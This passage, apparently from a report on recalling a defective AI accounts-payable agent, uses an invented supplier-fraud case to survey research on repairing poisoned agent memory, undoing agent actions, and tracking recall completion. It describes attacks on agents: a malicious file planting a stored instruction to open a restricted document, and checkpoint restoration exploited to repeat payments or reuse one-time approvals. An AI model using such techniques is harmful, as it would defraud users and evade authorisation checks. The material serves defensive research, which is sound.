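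On 11 April, the thief, posing as a supplier here called Calder Packaging, emails Mercer Foods, the invented customer in the supplier notice. By June, six items in the agent's memory depend on that email.

| Item | Derived from | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Bank record | The email of 11 April | Replace it with the account Calder confirms by phone |
| Cached payment details | Bank record | Recompute them |
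| April summary, which says that Calder has moved to a new bank | Bank record and 30 others | Rewrite it from the corrected records |
| Profile of Calder | April summary and older notes | Rewrite it after the summary |
| Learned procedure: accept Calder's changes of bank details by email | Bank record and the payment that followed | Remove it |
| Note that Calder's invoices fall due after 30 days | The contract, with the bank record also in view | Restore it unchanged after checking it against the contract |

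If Mercer corrected only the bank record, the agent could still use the cached details to pay the thief. The learned procedure is more dangerous, because the agent could follow it and skip the check that version 4.3 added.

#### Choosing what to rebuild

Rebuilding costs model calls, so MemoRepair weighs each item's value against its cost. Let *w* be the value of restoring an item, *c* the cost of rebuilding it, and λ a number that sets how much the operator cares about cost. The method chooses the set of items with the largest total of

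*w* − λ*c*

subject to two rules. It can't choose an item that is impossible to rebuild, and it can't choose an item without everything that item needs.

Zhao and colleagues set λ at 0.3. Suppose the April summary has a value of 1 and a cost of 10. Its net value is −2, so it is not worth rebuilding for its own sake. The profile of Calder has a value of 6 and a cost of 5, for a net value of 4.5, but rebuilding it requires the summary. Their combined net value is 2.5, so MemoRepair rebuilds both. If the profile's value were only 3, its net value would be 1.5 and the combined net value would be −0.5, so both would stay withdrawn.

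Hundreds of connected items have too many combinations to compare one by one, but a standard method called a minimum cut finds the best one exactly. The method can be pictured as water flowing through pipes from a tap to a drain. A pipe runs from the tap to each item with a positive net value, and from each item with a negative net value to the drain. Each of these pipes has a capacity equal to the size of the item's value. A pipe that can't be cut runs from each item to every item it depends on. The method stops the flow by cutting the set of pipes with the smallest total capacity. The items still connected to the tap are the ones to rebuild.

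In the example, water flows from the tap to the profile through a pipe of capacity 4.5, on to the summary, and into the drain through a pipe of capacity 2. Cutting the drain pipe removes less capacity than cutting the pipe from the tap, and it leaves both items connected to the tap. If the profile's net value were 1.5, the pipe from the tap would have the smaller capacity, and cutting it would leave neither item connected.

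#### What the tests found

Zhao and colleagues tested MemoRepair on two benchmarks, one based on agents' use of software tools and one on long histories of connected tasks. For comparison, six existing memory systems, including Mem0, handled the same deletions, corrections and tool changes with their usual methods. These systems left 69.8–94.3% of the affected items available for the agents to use, and 92.4–99.7% of the agents' later actions relied on invalid information.

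MemoRepair stopped the agent from using any affected item, but this follows from its design, since nothing can remain if the provenance is complete and the system withdraws every item the provenance identifies as affected. Deleting all the affected items had the same result. Restoring useful items is harder, and MemoRepair restored only 5.1–45.1% of those it classified as repairable. Trying to rebuild every possible item restored only slightly more, 5.5–48.8%, and cost more. Most of the loss therefore came from items that could not be rebuilt or that failed their tests.

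The rate was lowest for deletions and highest for corrections, which had a replacement for the bad item. This is encouraging for a recall of the accounts-payable agent, because Calder can supply the right account number.

The method's main weakness is that it assumes provenance is complete. One missing link can hide everything beyond it. When the researchers removed 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, and when they removed 5%, 61.8% did. Weak tests of the rebuilt items are also dangerous. Checking format alone wrongly passed 88.6% of cases and checking task performance alone wrongly passed 29.8%, while the full set of checks wrongly passed none.

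### Selective replay

Uyar's *Selective Revocation and Replay* takes a similar approach to agents that have stored an attacker's instructions. The system withdraws every stored item derived from a suspicious one, then repeats only the steps that wrote affected memories, using cleaned inputs. If it can't clean the inputs to a step, it restores an earlier checkpoint and repeats every step after it.

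Uyar argues that the repaired memory is independent of the bad items if four conditions hold. All influence between sessions must pass through stored items that the system tracks, and the provenance of those items must be complete. The list of suspicious items must include every bad item, though it may also include sound ones. Finally, repeating a step with the same inputs must give the same result. Language models often break the last condition because their answers vary, although an operator can reduce the variation.

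In one example, an agent that answers questions about travel expenses reads a malicious file containing an instruction to consult a restricted document whenever someone asks about reimbursement. The agent stores this instruction together with a harmless fact about contractors' allowances. Without repair, it keeps opening the restricted document in later sessions. Selective replay withdraws four items and repeats two memory-writing steps. The agent then returns to using the public travel policy and retains the fact about contractors' allowances.

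The larger test used eight series of tasks and a simple rule-based program in place of a language model. Full reset stopped the attacks but lost all the useful facts. Rollback and selective replay also stopped the attacks, and after either one the agent correctly answered 75% of later questions about those facts. For an agent that stores separate memories and searches them, selective replay needed 9 extra model calls and rollback needed 17. Doing nothing also took 8 calls, probably for the follow-up sessions, so the repair itself may have needed only 1 call with selective replay and 9 with rollback.

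Selective replay saved nothing for an agent that keeps one rolling summary. Each version of the summary builds on the last, so the system could not repair one step separately and had to use rollback instead, which took 17 calls.

Uyar also ran a real model on two of the eight series, three times each. The attack succeeded in all six runs without repair and in none of the six with it. The test was very small, and the system was told in advance which file was bad. The agent could only read local files, so there were no payments or emails to undo.

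### Which descendants need repair

A conclusion can depend on a false fact and still be correct. Suppose an agent marks suppliers as low-risk if they have either a long trading history or a bank guarantee, and one supplier seems to have both. If the guarantee turns out to be false, the conclusion still holds because the trading history is enough to support it.

In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 24 invented facts about supply chains, six of them false, and had it answer yes-or-no questions and store its conclusions. After they corrected the false facts, only about a quarter of the conclusions derived from a corrected fact were wrong.

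The researchers then asked a language model to record, for each conclusion, only the facts that materially supported it. For the longest chains of reasoning, these records covered about half of all descendants but 95–100% of the wrong ones. Random records of the same size and accuracy covered only about two-thirds of the wrong ones.

The selective records worked because they nearly always contained what Chae and colleagues call a certificate, a set of facts enough on their own to establish the conclusion. In the low-risk supplier example, the trading history is a certificate. As long as nothing in the certificate changes, the conclusion stands whatever happens to the other facts. With these records, the agent had to rederive 44–57% fewer conclusions, and its answers were almost as accurate as after a full repair.

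Chae and colleagues use this result to criticise the measure on which MemoRepair scored zero. That measure counts every descendant still in use as a failure, so their own method would have failed on 44–45% of descendants, although it repaired 97–100% of the wrong ones.

The criticism is fair, but the savings depend on the task. In a public test where the agent had to look up one fact to find the next, nearly every affected intermediate answer became wrong, so few could be kept. Bank details are similar because a new account number changes every payment instruction that uses it. The separate model call to identify the supporting facts also used about 100,000 tokens per test run with one model and saved only 2,000 to 2,500, though the savings might compare better with longer documents.

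A recall may also have to begin before anyone knows the correct facts. The researchers in this study knew them when they began the repair, but Mercer may wait days for a supplier to answer the phone. Until then, nobody knows which conclusions are wrong. The agent should therefore withdraw everything that could be affected and use the certificates to decide what to restore first. It could restore the note on Calder's payment terms at once, because the contract alone supports it.

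For the initial withdrawal, the safest record is the one Ameur and colleagues recommend, which lists everything the model had in view when it wrote an item. When they recorded only the three most similar sources, the subject of 13 of the 71 secrets still leaked from summaries of whole sessions. When they recorded everything in view, nothing leaked. The cost is that a withdrawal reaches much further. If a share *p* of the original messages is bad and a memory draws on *f* messages, the chance that the memory is unaffected is roughly

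(1 − *p*)^*f*

If 1% of messages are bad, a memory based on four messages has a 96% chance of being unaffected, and one based on 100 messages has a 37% chance. The measurements were close to the formula's predictions. Erasing 1% of messages made 73.0% of derived memories unreadable when the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, but only 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. An agent that bases each memory on a few messages is therefore much easier to recall, and in these tests such memories also led to better answers.

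### When 90 days of memory are suspect

These methods all start from a known set of bad items. After a recall, the provider may know only that version 4.2 was defective from 3 March to 31 May. If the provider treats everything that version wrote as a root, selective repair could withdraw most of the agent's memory for a customer that joined in February.

Methods that look for unusual memories don't help here. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that slightly disturbs the numerical representation of each memory and gradually reduces the influence of those that react abnormally. The method doesn't require a record of where memories came from, and it cut the success of one type of attack by over 95%. But it assumes that only a small fraction of memories are bad and compares each one with the average. After 90 days of faulty writing, the bad memories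 may be part of that average. A false account number that arrived in an ordinary email may also not look abnormal.

The provider can narrow the roots by working out what the fault could have affected. If engineers can show that version 4.2 handled everything correctly except emailed changes of bank details, the roots are only those changes, not the whole 90 days of memory. If they can't show this, for instance because the fault lay in the model's general behaviour, everything from the period remains suspect.

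Suppose Mercer's agent holds 2,000 items on 1 June and accepted 12 emailed changes during the 90 days. The numbers are invented.

| Items in memory | Number | Treatment |
|---|---:|---|
| Written before 3 March and not rewritten since | 1,100 | Keep |
| Written in the 90 days, and linked to one of the 12 changes | 80 | Withdraw, call the supplier and rebuild |
| Written in the 90 days, with complete provenance and no such link | 620 | Keep, but check a sample |
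| Written in the 90 days, with missing provenance | 200 | Withdraw and rebuild from the original documents |

Mercer withdraws 280 items (14% of the memory) under the narrow definition of the fault and 900 (45%) under the broad one. The date an item was last changed matters more than the date it was created, because version 4.2 may have rewritten a profile created in January.

A sample can test whether the narrow definition is right. If 31 of the 620 apparently sound items (5%) were false, a random sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. But 31 false items would be far too many if they could be account numbers. Mercer should therefore check every stored bank account against its own records and use sampling only for less dangerous items.

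#### Reading the documents again

The broad definition is less destructive than it sounds, because the original documents may still be available. Most of the sources in a recall are genuine invoices and emails that a faulty program processed, so the corrected version can read them again. The deletion tests differed in that the researchers wanted to erase the source itself.

Ameur and colleagues offer some evidence that this works. After erasing 1% of messages, they had a small model rewrite the 26 affected session summaries from the surviving material, which took 14 minutes on an ordinary processor. The agent's answers were then at least as good as before the erasure, though the test had only 60 questions.

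For a customer with a snapshot from 2 March, the simplest repair may be to restore it, reapply later deletions and have version 4.3 read everything that has arrived since. This doesn't require a record of where each memory from the faulty period came from. Suppose each of the 8,500 hosted customers received 1,200 emails and invoices in the 90 days, and each document takes one model call at an invented price of one cent. Rereading them would then cost $102,000, or $12 per customer. On the earlier invented figures, false details in memory still cause $40 of expected harm per customer over two weeks even with the hold on, so rereading would be worth the money if it removed a third of that harm.

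The 12 emailed changes are still in the mailbox, so version 4.3 will read the forged ones again and must keep each account on hold until the supplier confirms it by phone. The agent must also write only to its memory during the repair, because otherwise it could mistake an old invoice for a new one and pay it twice. *Forgetting Without Restarting* deals with this by simulating consequential actions during a replay instead of repeating them.

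Some information appears only in conversations, not in documents. A clerk may have told the agent that a supplier closes in August, and a snapshot from March doesn't contain this. The provider should keep the clerks' messages and have the new version read them too. It should not reuse the old version's summaries of those conversations, because they may also be unreliable.

The provider should question the repaired agent directly, for example about Calder's account number. In the tests by Saleh and colleagues, the first question produced 3,081 of the 3,088 successful recoveries of a secret. A wrong answer is a quick sign that the repair has failed, though a correct one doesn't prove that the whole memory is clean.

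The 1,200 self-hosted customers would have to run the repair on their own machines. The provider can supply a program that sorts the memory into the four groups in the table, but can't create provenance that version 4.2 never recorded. Some newer products do record it. *Learning by Doing* (2026) describes one, Zep Agent Skills, in which each learned procedure cites the work it came from. According to Lin and colleagues, if someone deletes a cited record, the product withdraws the procedures that depend on it until somebody repairs them.

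### If the memory trained a model

A provider may use records of its agents' work to train the next model. False information in those records then affects the model's parameters, which cleaning the agent's memory doesn't change. A model is unlikely to memorise one supplier's account number from a single record, but thousands of records in which an agent accepted emailed changes could teach it to accept them too.

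Zhao and colleagues tested this with a small set of extra parameters that adapts a model to use tools. They scored each repair from 0 to 100% on how well it suppressed the invalid material.

| Repair | Suppression in the model | Later actions that used invalid stored items |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 8.7% | 100% |
| Stored items only | 12.5% | 0% |
| Model only | 85.7% | 83.4% |
| Both | 86.4% | 0% |

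Each repair left the other problem mostly unsolved. Retraining the extra parameters from scratch without the invalid material gave the best suppression, 91.8%, but took 8.4 times as much computing as the researchers' usual method. They don't claim that the methods that need less computing completely erase anything from a model.

The accounts-payable provider should therefore record which customers' data trained each version of its model. If a version was trained on records from the 90 days, the cleanest remedy is to return to a model trained before 3 March and repeat the later training without those records. For a large model, this may be too expensive to do quickly. In the meantime, the payment tool can block payments to any account that nobody has confirmed, whatever the model has learned.

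## Reversing what the agent did in other systems

Repairing the agent's memory keeps it from paying the thief again but does not recover the money it has already sent. In the invented example, on 28 April Mercer Foods' agent sent the thief $8,200 meant for Calder Packaging. Calder still has an unpaid invoice and an email saying the money is on its way. Mercer's accounting software lists the thief's account under Calder's name and shows the invoice as paid. Each of these effects needs a separate remedy, and some cannot be fully undone.

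### Restoration, compensation and permanent effects

Some actions have an exact inverse. If an agent creates a file, someone can delete it. Other actions allow only compensation, a new action that offsets the old one, such as cancelling a booking for a fee. Still others, such as deleting the only copy of a record, allow neither.

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) argue that a better model or planner cannot remove the burden of compensating for an action once the agent has taken it. Even a very capable agent cannot unsend a delivered email. Only different tools or workflows would help, such as a booking service that allows cancellation or a workflow that leaves irreversible steps until last. Their proof follows almost directly from their definitions, but the practical point is sound. A provider has to make an action reversible before the agent takes it, because by the time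 of a recall it is too late.

The same action can also become harder to reverse as time passes. Mercer can cancel a payment that is still waiting in the scheduler. Once the bank has sent it, the receiving bank may be able to return the money until the thief withdraws it. By 1 June, when the provider pauses the agent, the thief has had Calder's $8,200 for 34 days.

Researchers disagree on how to classify sent emails. Zhai and colleagues say a correction can compensate for one. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, treat the intended delivery of content to an outsider as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message. The better classification depends on what the email did. The message to Calder caused harm by creating a false belief, and a correction repairs most of that harm. If the agent had sent Calder's contract to the thief, a second email could not have taken the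 information back.

### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi define five classes and suggest how freely an agent should act in each. The last column of the table applies these classes to the accounts-payable agent.

| Class | What recovery involves | Suggested rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to recover | Act freely | Read an invoice |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify | Edit a private note about a supplier |
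| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | Record a payment in the ledger, where a second entry can offset it |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Send money that the receiving bank may agree to return |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing that would recall or offset the effect | Never act alone | Email a supplier's contract to a stranger |

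An earlier state can be restored exactly only if somebody recorded it in full, whoever restores it already has the authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The false account number in Mercer's software could meet all three conditions until 28 April, when the bank acted on it. Mercer can still correct the number, but that no longer restores the original situation.

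Waghmare and Sufi also rated 536 tools that agents can call through 20 Model Context Protocol servers. They put 333 in R0. The other 203 can change something, and they include 115 (56.7%) in R4 and only 31 in R1.

The researchers prepared these draft ratings with AI assistance. The ratings describe tools, not actions that agents have taken. A tool's base rating reflects the broadest effect it can have, so a general database tool is rated R4 even if most calls to it change a single row that somebody could restore. The 56.7% therefore does not mean that more than half of what agents do is irreversible.

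The ratings are also disputable. Sufi, a co-author, reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and rated 148. Only 75 of these ratings (50.7%) matched the registry, and 67 of the other 73 were higher. Sufi kept only one of the 31 R1 tools at R1. The review can't establish which ratings are right, because Sufi is a co-author and saw the AI's suggestions, and part of the gap comes from how much a reviewer counts as disclosure. Still, a provider should test an undo command before relying on it, because reasonable ratings of the same tool can differ this much.

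### The later-writer problem

Restoring the old state can destroy work others have done since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small text files. An agent edited a file, another writer sometimes changed it afterwards, and the researchers tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit.

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole old file | Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Merge the versions |
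|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | File restored | File restored | File restored |
| Another writer changed a different paragraph | Later work lost | Left for a person | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| Another writer changed the same line | Later work lost | Left for a person | Left for a person |

The database tests showed how easily such a loss can go unnoticed. An agent created a table, and someone else later added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its earlier state, so a check against that state would have passed even though the other person's row was gone. In another test, a command reversed an agent's change to a row only if the row still held the value the agent had written. The command worked when someone had since edited a different row, and it left the newer value in place when someone had edited the same row.

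The tests used a few artificial files and tables, and the changes always came one after another. Simultaneous changes would be harder to handle. But the conditional update is simple enough for a recall to adopt. Suppose a Mercer clerk corrected Calder's address on 20 May. Restoring Calder's whole record from a March backup would bring back the old address. The provider's repair tool should instead change only the account number, and only if it is still the thief's, which ends in 4471. If it isn't, a clerk may have already corrected it, and a person should check the record.

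In the same tests, the researchers could reverse these row changes because they had saved the earlier values, even though the general database tool that made them is in R4. A provider that saves the old value before each write can make many actions easier to reverse, as long as no outsider has acted on them.

### The saga pattern

Most of what an agent does takes several steps in several systems, and a failure halfway leaves some of them done. Databases can prevent this for short jobs by locking everything until all the steps succeed, but nobody can lock a bank, an airline and a hotel for an afternoon. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga for such long jobs. A saga pairs each step with a compensating step. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating steps for everything already done, starting with the most recent. With four steps *T* and their compensating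 steps *C*, a failure at the last step gives

*T*₁ → *T*₂ → *T*₃ → *T*₄ fails → *C*₃ → *C*₂ → *C*₁

The failed step needs no compensation, because each step either happens completely or has no effect. Compensation runs in reverse order because later steps may rely on earlier ones. If an agent creates a supplier record and then attaches a contract to it, deleting the record first would leave the contract attached to nothing.

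*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applied the pattern to groups of AI agents. In its travel example, one agent books a hotel and another a train. If the flight booking then fails, the system cancels both. To do this, it records each step's inputs, outputs and status, the action that would reverse the step, and what that action needs to work. It also keeps a graph of which steps depend on which. The paper's demonstrations include planning a Thanksgiving dinner and coordinating travel to a wedding, so they are weak evidence about real payments.

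A saga normally starts compensating when a step fails, but the payment to the thief appeared to succeed. Nothing would have triggered the compensating steps until the recall, up to 90 days later. By then a cancellation period may have expired, and other people may have done work that depends on the result.

Strict reverse order can also be wrong in a recall. The agent changed Calder's account number, paid the invoice, marked it as paid and emailed Calder. In reverse order, Mercer would correct the email, reopen the invoice, ask the bank to recover the money and then fix the account number. The call to the bank is the most urgent step, but it would come third, and Mercer could pay the thief again if it reopened the invoice before fixing the account number. Mercer should call the bank first, then fix the number, then reopen the invoice. Reverse order should apply only where one compensating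 step depends on another, and a dependency graph like SagaLLM's can show those dependencies.

Later systems have developed the idea differently. STRATUS, as Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) describe it in *POLAR*, keeps a stack of executed actions and uses a single "Undo Agent" to reverse them. *Mnemosyne* (2026) undoes a record by adding a new one, never deleting the original. It also blocks any compensation that would leave a valid later record depending on an invalidated one, which automatically protects some later work. Undoing one agent's actions remains difficult when several agents have been working on the same data at once because, as Tallam points out, the compensation may have to be coordinated with the other agents' actions.

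Before the agent acts, POLAR searches for a sequence of steps that would reverse the proposed action, scores the sequence by its weakest step, and blocks the action if the score is below 0.80. In simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, this raised the average task score in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and business. Stronger models often did worse with it. Blocking every action that is hard to undo can also prevent an agent from doing its job, for example if that job is paying suppliers.

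In their survey of agents that keep lasting state, Ding and colleagues call rollback "the rarest capability" and also treat it as a new target for attackers.

### How restoring a checkpoint can repeat a payment

Many agent products let an operator return an agent to a checkpoint, a saved copy of its earlier state, after a crash or a mistake. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed how a thief could exploit this. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent generates a random reference number, and the bank pays. The agent then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, which sends a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The software restores the checkpoint from before the payment, so the agent has no record of having paid and tries again with a new reference number. The bank treats this as a new order and pays Bob another $500.

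Banks and payment companies already guard against repeated orders by rejecting a reference number they have seen before. That works with ordinary software, which sends an identical request when it retries. An agent rewrites the request each time, and small details change. In the researchers' tests with a simulated bank, all ten restorations led to a duplicate payment, compared with none of the ten runs without a restoration. The researchers also found reports of related faults, such as repeated tool calls and duplicate charges, in 12 agent frameworks.

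Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also make used permissions work again. In a second attack, an employee gets a manager's one-time approval to delete a customer's data, restores the agent to the moment before it used the approval, and has it delete a different customer's data. This worked in both attempts when the server checked only the approval's signature, but failed when the server kept a list of used approvals.

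Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log, outside the agent, of every irreversible call. After a restoration, a second AI model would compare each new call with the log. If the call repeated an old one, the agent would get the recorded answer and nothing would happen at the bank. The system would block a call with a different recipient until someone explicitly allowed it as a new branch of work. They have not built this yet, and the second model could make mistakes or be tricked. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) went further by measuring how five frameworks behave when they resume from a checkpoint, and it provided a fix.

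The risk matters for a recall because one way to repair an agent's memory is to restore a snapshot from before the fault. If Mercer's agent were restored to 2 March, it would not remember any payment made since. A simple safeguard is to build the reference number from the supplier's name and the invoice number, so that a second order for invoice 1187 carries the same reference as the first. This would not catch every duplicate. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent responding to a timeout may split a request or switch to another tool, and a split payment would probably carry new references. The restored agent should therefore be unable to make payments until someone has loaded the bank's list of payments into it.

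### Holding effects back until the task is checked

Some recoveries would be unnecessary if the agent's actions did not take effect immediately. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets an agent work through a whole task before anything becomes final. The system writes file changes to a temporary copy and holds messages, payments and other outside actions in an outbox. At the end, it checks the task as a whole, including which information led to which action, and either releases everything or discards it.

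Checking the whole task can reveal problems that aren't visible in any single step. In one example, an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log, and uses the summary to draft a message to colleagues. Each step is routine, but together they would send information derived from the key to a chat channel.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks. Without protection, the harmful action went through in all 45. Adapted versions of existing defences stopped it in 14, and Cordon stopped it in all 45. They designed the tasks around risks that span several steps, which Cordon was built to catch, so its advantage in everyday use is probably smaller.

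| How the test handled risky actions | Mean task time, including any wait for approval | Change |
|---|---:|---:|
| No Cordon | 25.55 seconds | – |
| Cordon, approve all | 31.35 seconds | +22.7% |
| Cordon, mixed decisions | 31.12 seconds | +21.8% |
| Cordon, reject all | 23.64 seconds | −7.5% |

Rejection saved time because it ended tasks early. Cordon itself accounted for 22–23% of the running time, excluding the wait for approval. All of these tasks were risky, so the times do not show how much Cordon would slow ordinary work. On two standard sets of harmless tasks, agents succeeded about as often with Cordon as without it.

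One of Cordon's rules could have caught the accounts-payable fault. It bars untrusted input, such as an email asking to change bank details, from justifying a sensitive change unless the change passes a check. But Cordon protects only actions that pass through it, and once it releases a payment, it can only keep records that help with compensation. Delaying payments alone would have helped little. If the agent had held every payment for a day, and payments were spread evenly over the 90 days, the provider could have cancelled about 1% of them when it discovered the fault.

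### Revoking access without losing the means of repair

Revoking the agent's credentials stops new payments, but Mercer may need the same credentials to cancel a pending payment or correct a record. In an orderly stop, Mercer can revoke them last, but it cannot wait if a thief has a copy of the credentials. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* explains that revocation does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted. Revoking the credentials immediately can therefore leave a payment to the thief pending and remove the authority needed to cancel it.

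*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes a similar problem. A user's agent pays a deposit to reserve a flat. The letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification, and a security monitor rightly ends the process. The user's data is safe, but the deposit is lost, and nobody asked the user which loss was worse. Bhatia and Neuman want each token that allows a costly action to also carry its compensating action. An instruction in the first agent's plan would not be enough, because the second company's agent sees only the token, not the plan.

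A recall also needs a separate credential for reversing the agent's actions, because a bank that rejects a revoked token would normally reject any remedy attached to it as well. The bank and the accounting software could issue this recovery credential at the same time as the ordinary one. Its holder could look up the agent's past transactions, cancel those still pending, request the return of completed ones, and restore any record that nobody has changed since the agent did. The holder could not start a new payment, and any returned money could go only to the account it came from. Mercer would store the credential away from the agent. It would stay inactive until Mercer, or the provider under its contract, switched it on for a recall, and it would expire after perhaps 30 days.

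An experiment in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives some reason to think that separate permissions can work. Coding agents prepared software for release and then lost their approval to publish it. A service that checked only whether the files had changed still published all 12 releases, while one that rechecked the approval just before publishing released none. In 11 of the 12 cases where the recheck blocked publication, the agents then published to a test site for which they had separate permission, as their instructions allowed, so losing one permission did not have to end all useful work. However, the agents were only publishing software, so the experiment did not test whether separate permissions would work for undoing earlier actions.

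#### Objections to a recovery credential

A thief could also steal the recovery credential, which would not let them take money but would let them cancel genuine payments and leave suppliers unpaid. Limiting the credential to transactions in the agent's log would reduce the damage only slightly, since most of those are genuine. Requiring a second person to approve each batch of cancellations would be better protection.

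The credential might also remain valid after the reason for it has gone. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) tested this with 112 operations, including recovery steps, whose authorisation had lapsed or changed. A system that relied on the earlier approval rejected none of them. One that rechecked the authorisation before each sensitive step rejected all 112, and still allowed legitimate recovery in all 16 cases where the authorisation remained valid. These were scripted tests on local machines, so they do not show how quickly a revocation would reach several banks. Bhatia and Neuman point out that tokens that work without contacting their issuer are hard to cancel, so a recovery credential should require a check with its issuer, even if that delays cancelling a payment by a second.

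Bhatia and Neuman raise a subtler objection to their own proposal. If mistakes become easy to undo, developers may take less care to prevent them. They have not measured this effect, and similar claims that seat belts make drivers less careful remain in dispute. The danger seems small for payments to thieves, where recovery is slow and often fails, but more serious for small errors that software can reverse without anyone noticing. Bhatia and Neuman suggest permanently recording every recovery against the agent responsible, which would also give the provider an early sign of a fault.

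The biggest obstacle is that a recovery credential cannot add a function the bank doesn't have. Some services can cancel a submitted request, some can report whether it went through, and others can do neither. Customers also have a simpler alternative, because a Mercer clerk can log in and call the bank. If each of the 8,500 hosted customers spent 20 minutes reporting one misdirected payment, the work would total about 2,800 hours, but it would be spread across all of them. The credential's advantage is speed, because the provider could send every return request within minutes of finding the fault, while customers may take days to read their notices.

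### Sorting the effects for Mercer

The table sorts the defective version's main effects on Mercer and its suppliers into Waghmare and Sufi's classes, though some effects are borderline.

| Effect | Class | Remedy | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to a false account, still in the scheduler | Restorable | Cancel it and return the invoice to the queue | Provider if hosted, otherwise Mercer |
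| Payment order at the bank, not yet carried out | Compensable | Ask the bank to cancel it, then confirm that it did | Mercer, then its bank |
| Money in the thief's account | Hard to recover | Ask for a freeze and a return | Mercer's bank and the receiving bank |
| Money the thief has withdrawn | Irreversible | Report the theft, pay Calder and claim for the loss | Mercer, with evidence from the provider |
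| Genuine invoice paid twice | Compensable | Refund, or a credit on the next invoice | The supplier, at Mercer's request |
| Email telling Calder that Mercer had paid | Compensable in effect, though nobody can unsend it | Send a correction and call | Mercer, using the provider's draft |
| Confidential details emailed to the thief | Irreversible | Warn the supplier and change whatever the thief could use | Mercer |
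| False account number in Mercer's software | Restorable if nobody has used it | Put back the number the supplier has confirmed, and leave later edits alone | Mercer, using the provider's repair tool |
| Invoice 1187 marked as paid | Compensable | Add an offsetting entry and reopen the invoice | Mercer's accounts department |

Mercer should first try to recover the money that may still be in a thief's account, because each hour of delay makes recovery less likely and the other remedies can usually wait a day.

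The party that acts may not be the one that bears the loss. The provider's software dropped the check, Mercer chose to let it pay without further review, and the receiving bank opened an account for a thief. Bhatia and Neuman consider it legally unsettled who is responsible for a remedy that spans several organisations. The provider's contracts should therefore say who must request a return, by when, and who pays if it fails. Calder had no part in those decisions, so Mercer should not make it wait for the $8,200 while the others argue.

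## Measuring completion and the risk that remains

During a recall, someone has to track how many customers have completed it and how much harm the others could still suffer. Car makers have long reported completed repairs to NHTSA, and their figures are a useful starting point. But for an agent, a single completion rate can be high even when most of the danger remains.

### The completion rate

NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) gives the standard formula:

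completion rate = vehicles remedied ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable) × 100

The remedied vehicles include those that needed only an inspection and those that went back into a manufacturer's or dealer's inventory.

Exclusions raise the completion rate without any extra repairs. If a manufacturer recalls 100,000 cars and repairs 60,000, the rate is 60%. If it then reports 20,000 of the others as scrapped or exported, the rate rises to 75%. This is fair if those cars are gone, because a scrapped car endangers nobody. But NHTSA cannot verify the numbers of exclusions and repairs that manufacturers report.

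The accounts-payable provider has installed version 4.3 for 9,700 of its 10,000 customers, or 97%. If it excluded the 300 reseller customers because it could not reach them, the rate would be 100%, although their copies might still be paying thieves. The formula allows deductions for "other legitimate reasons", which a provider could stretch to cover customers it cannot reach. A provider should exclude an installation only if it has evidence that the agent no longer runs there.

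The reported number of repairs can also be wrong. In one of the Ford recalls described earlier, only 86.1% of recorded repairs left the car with the right software. If a manufacturer with the same error rate reported 90% completion, the true rate would be about 77%.

### What is a normal rate?

Of the vehicles that major manufacturers recalled from 2010 to 2022, 61% were repaired by the fifth quarter of reporting. The average for 2024 vehicle recalls was 73.4%. The first figure covers only cars and other light vehicles from the largest makers, while the second also covers heavy trucks and school buses, so the difference between them doesn't cleanly measure progress. For 2015, the narrower group's rate was 52%, while NHTSA's average for all vehicle types was 63.9%.

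Weighting may explain part of this gap. The 61% figure gives each vehicle equal weight, so large recalls count for more. NHTSA illustrates the effect with two recalls by the car maker FCA, one that reached 100% of about 700 vehicles and one that reached 86% of about 3,000. The weighted rate is 89%, whereas a simple average would be 93%. NHTSA does not mention weighting in its notes to the 73.4% figure.

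The 2024 average also leaves out recalls with fewer than five quarters of reports, unless they had already reached 100%. Recalls whose remedy came late are more likely to be missing, so the final average for that year could be lower.

Average completion rates are a poor guide to any one recall. NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* covers recalls that reached their eighth quarterly report in 2025, and their rates range from 0% to 100%. NHTSA warns against using these figures to compare manufacturers, because parts shortages delay some remedies.

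### Age and delay

Completion falls as vehicles get older and as owners wait longer for a remedy.

| Factor | Group | Completion rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Age of the oldest vehicle in the recall | 0–3 years | 84.1% |
| | 4–9 years | 62.6% |
| | 10 years or more | 34.2% |
| Time until owners hear that a remedy is available | Within 60 days | About 67% |
| | A year or more | About 45% |

The age figures cover recalls from 2018 to 2022, and the delay figures go back to 2010. Another edition of the same report, also on NHTSA's website, gives 34.2% for vehicles aged four to nine and 62.6% for those aged ten or more, which would mean that the oldest cars had a higher completion rate than middle-aged ones. That contradicts the report's text and its figures by model year, so somebody probably swapped the two rows. The same edition puts the effect of delay at about 80% and 50%. In both editions, delay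 goes with lower completion, but the size of the gap differs.

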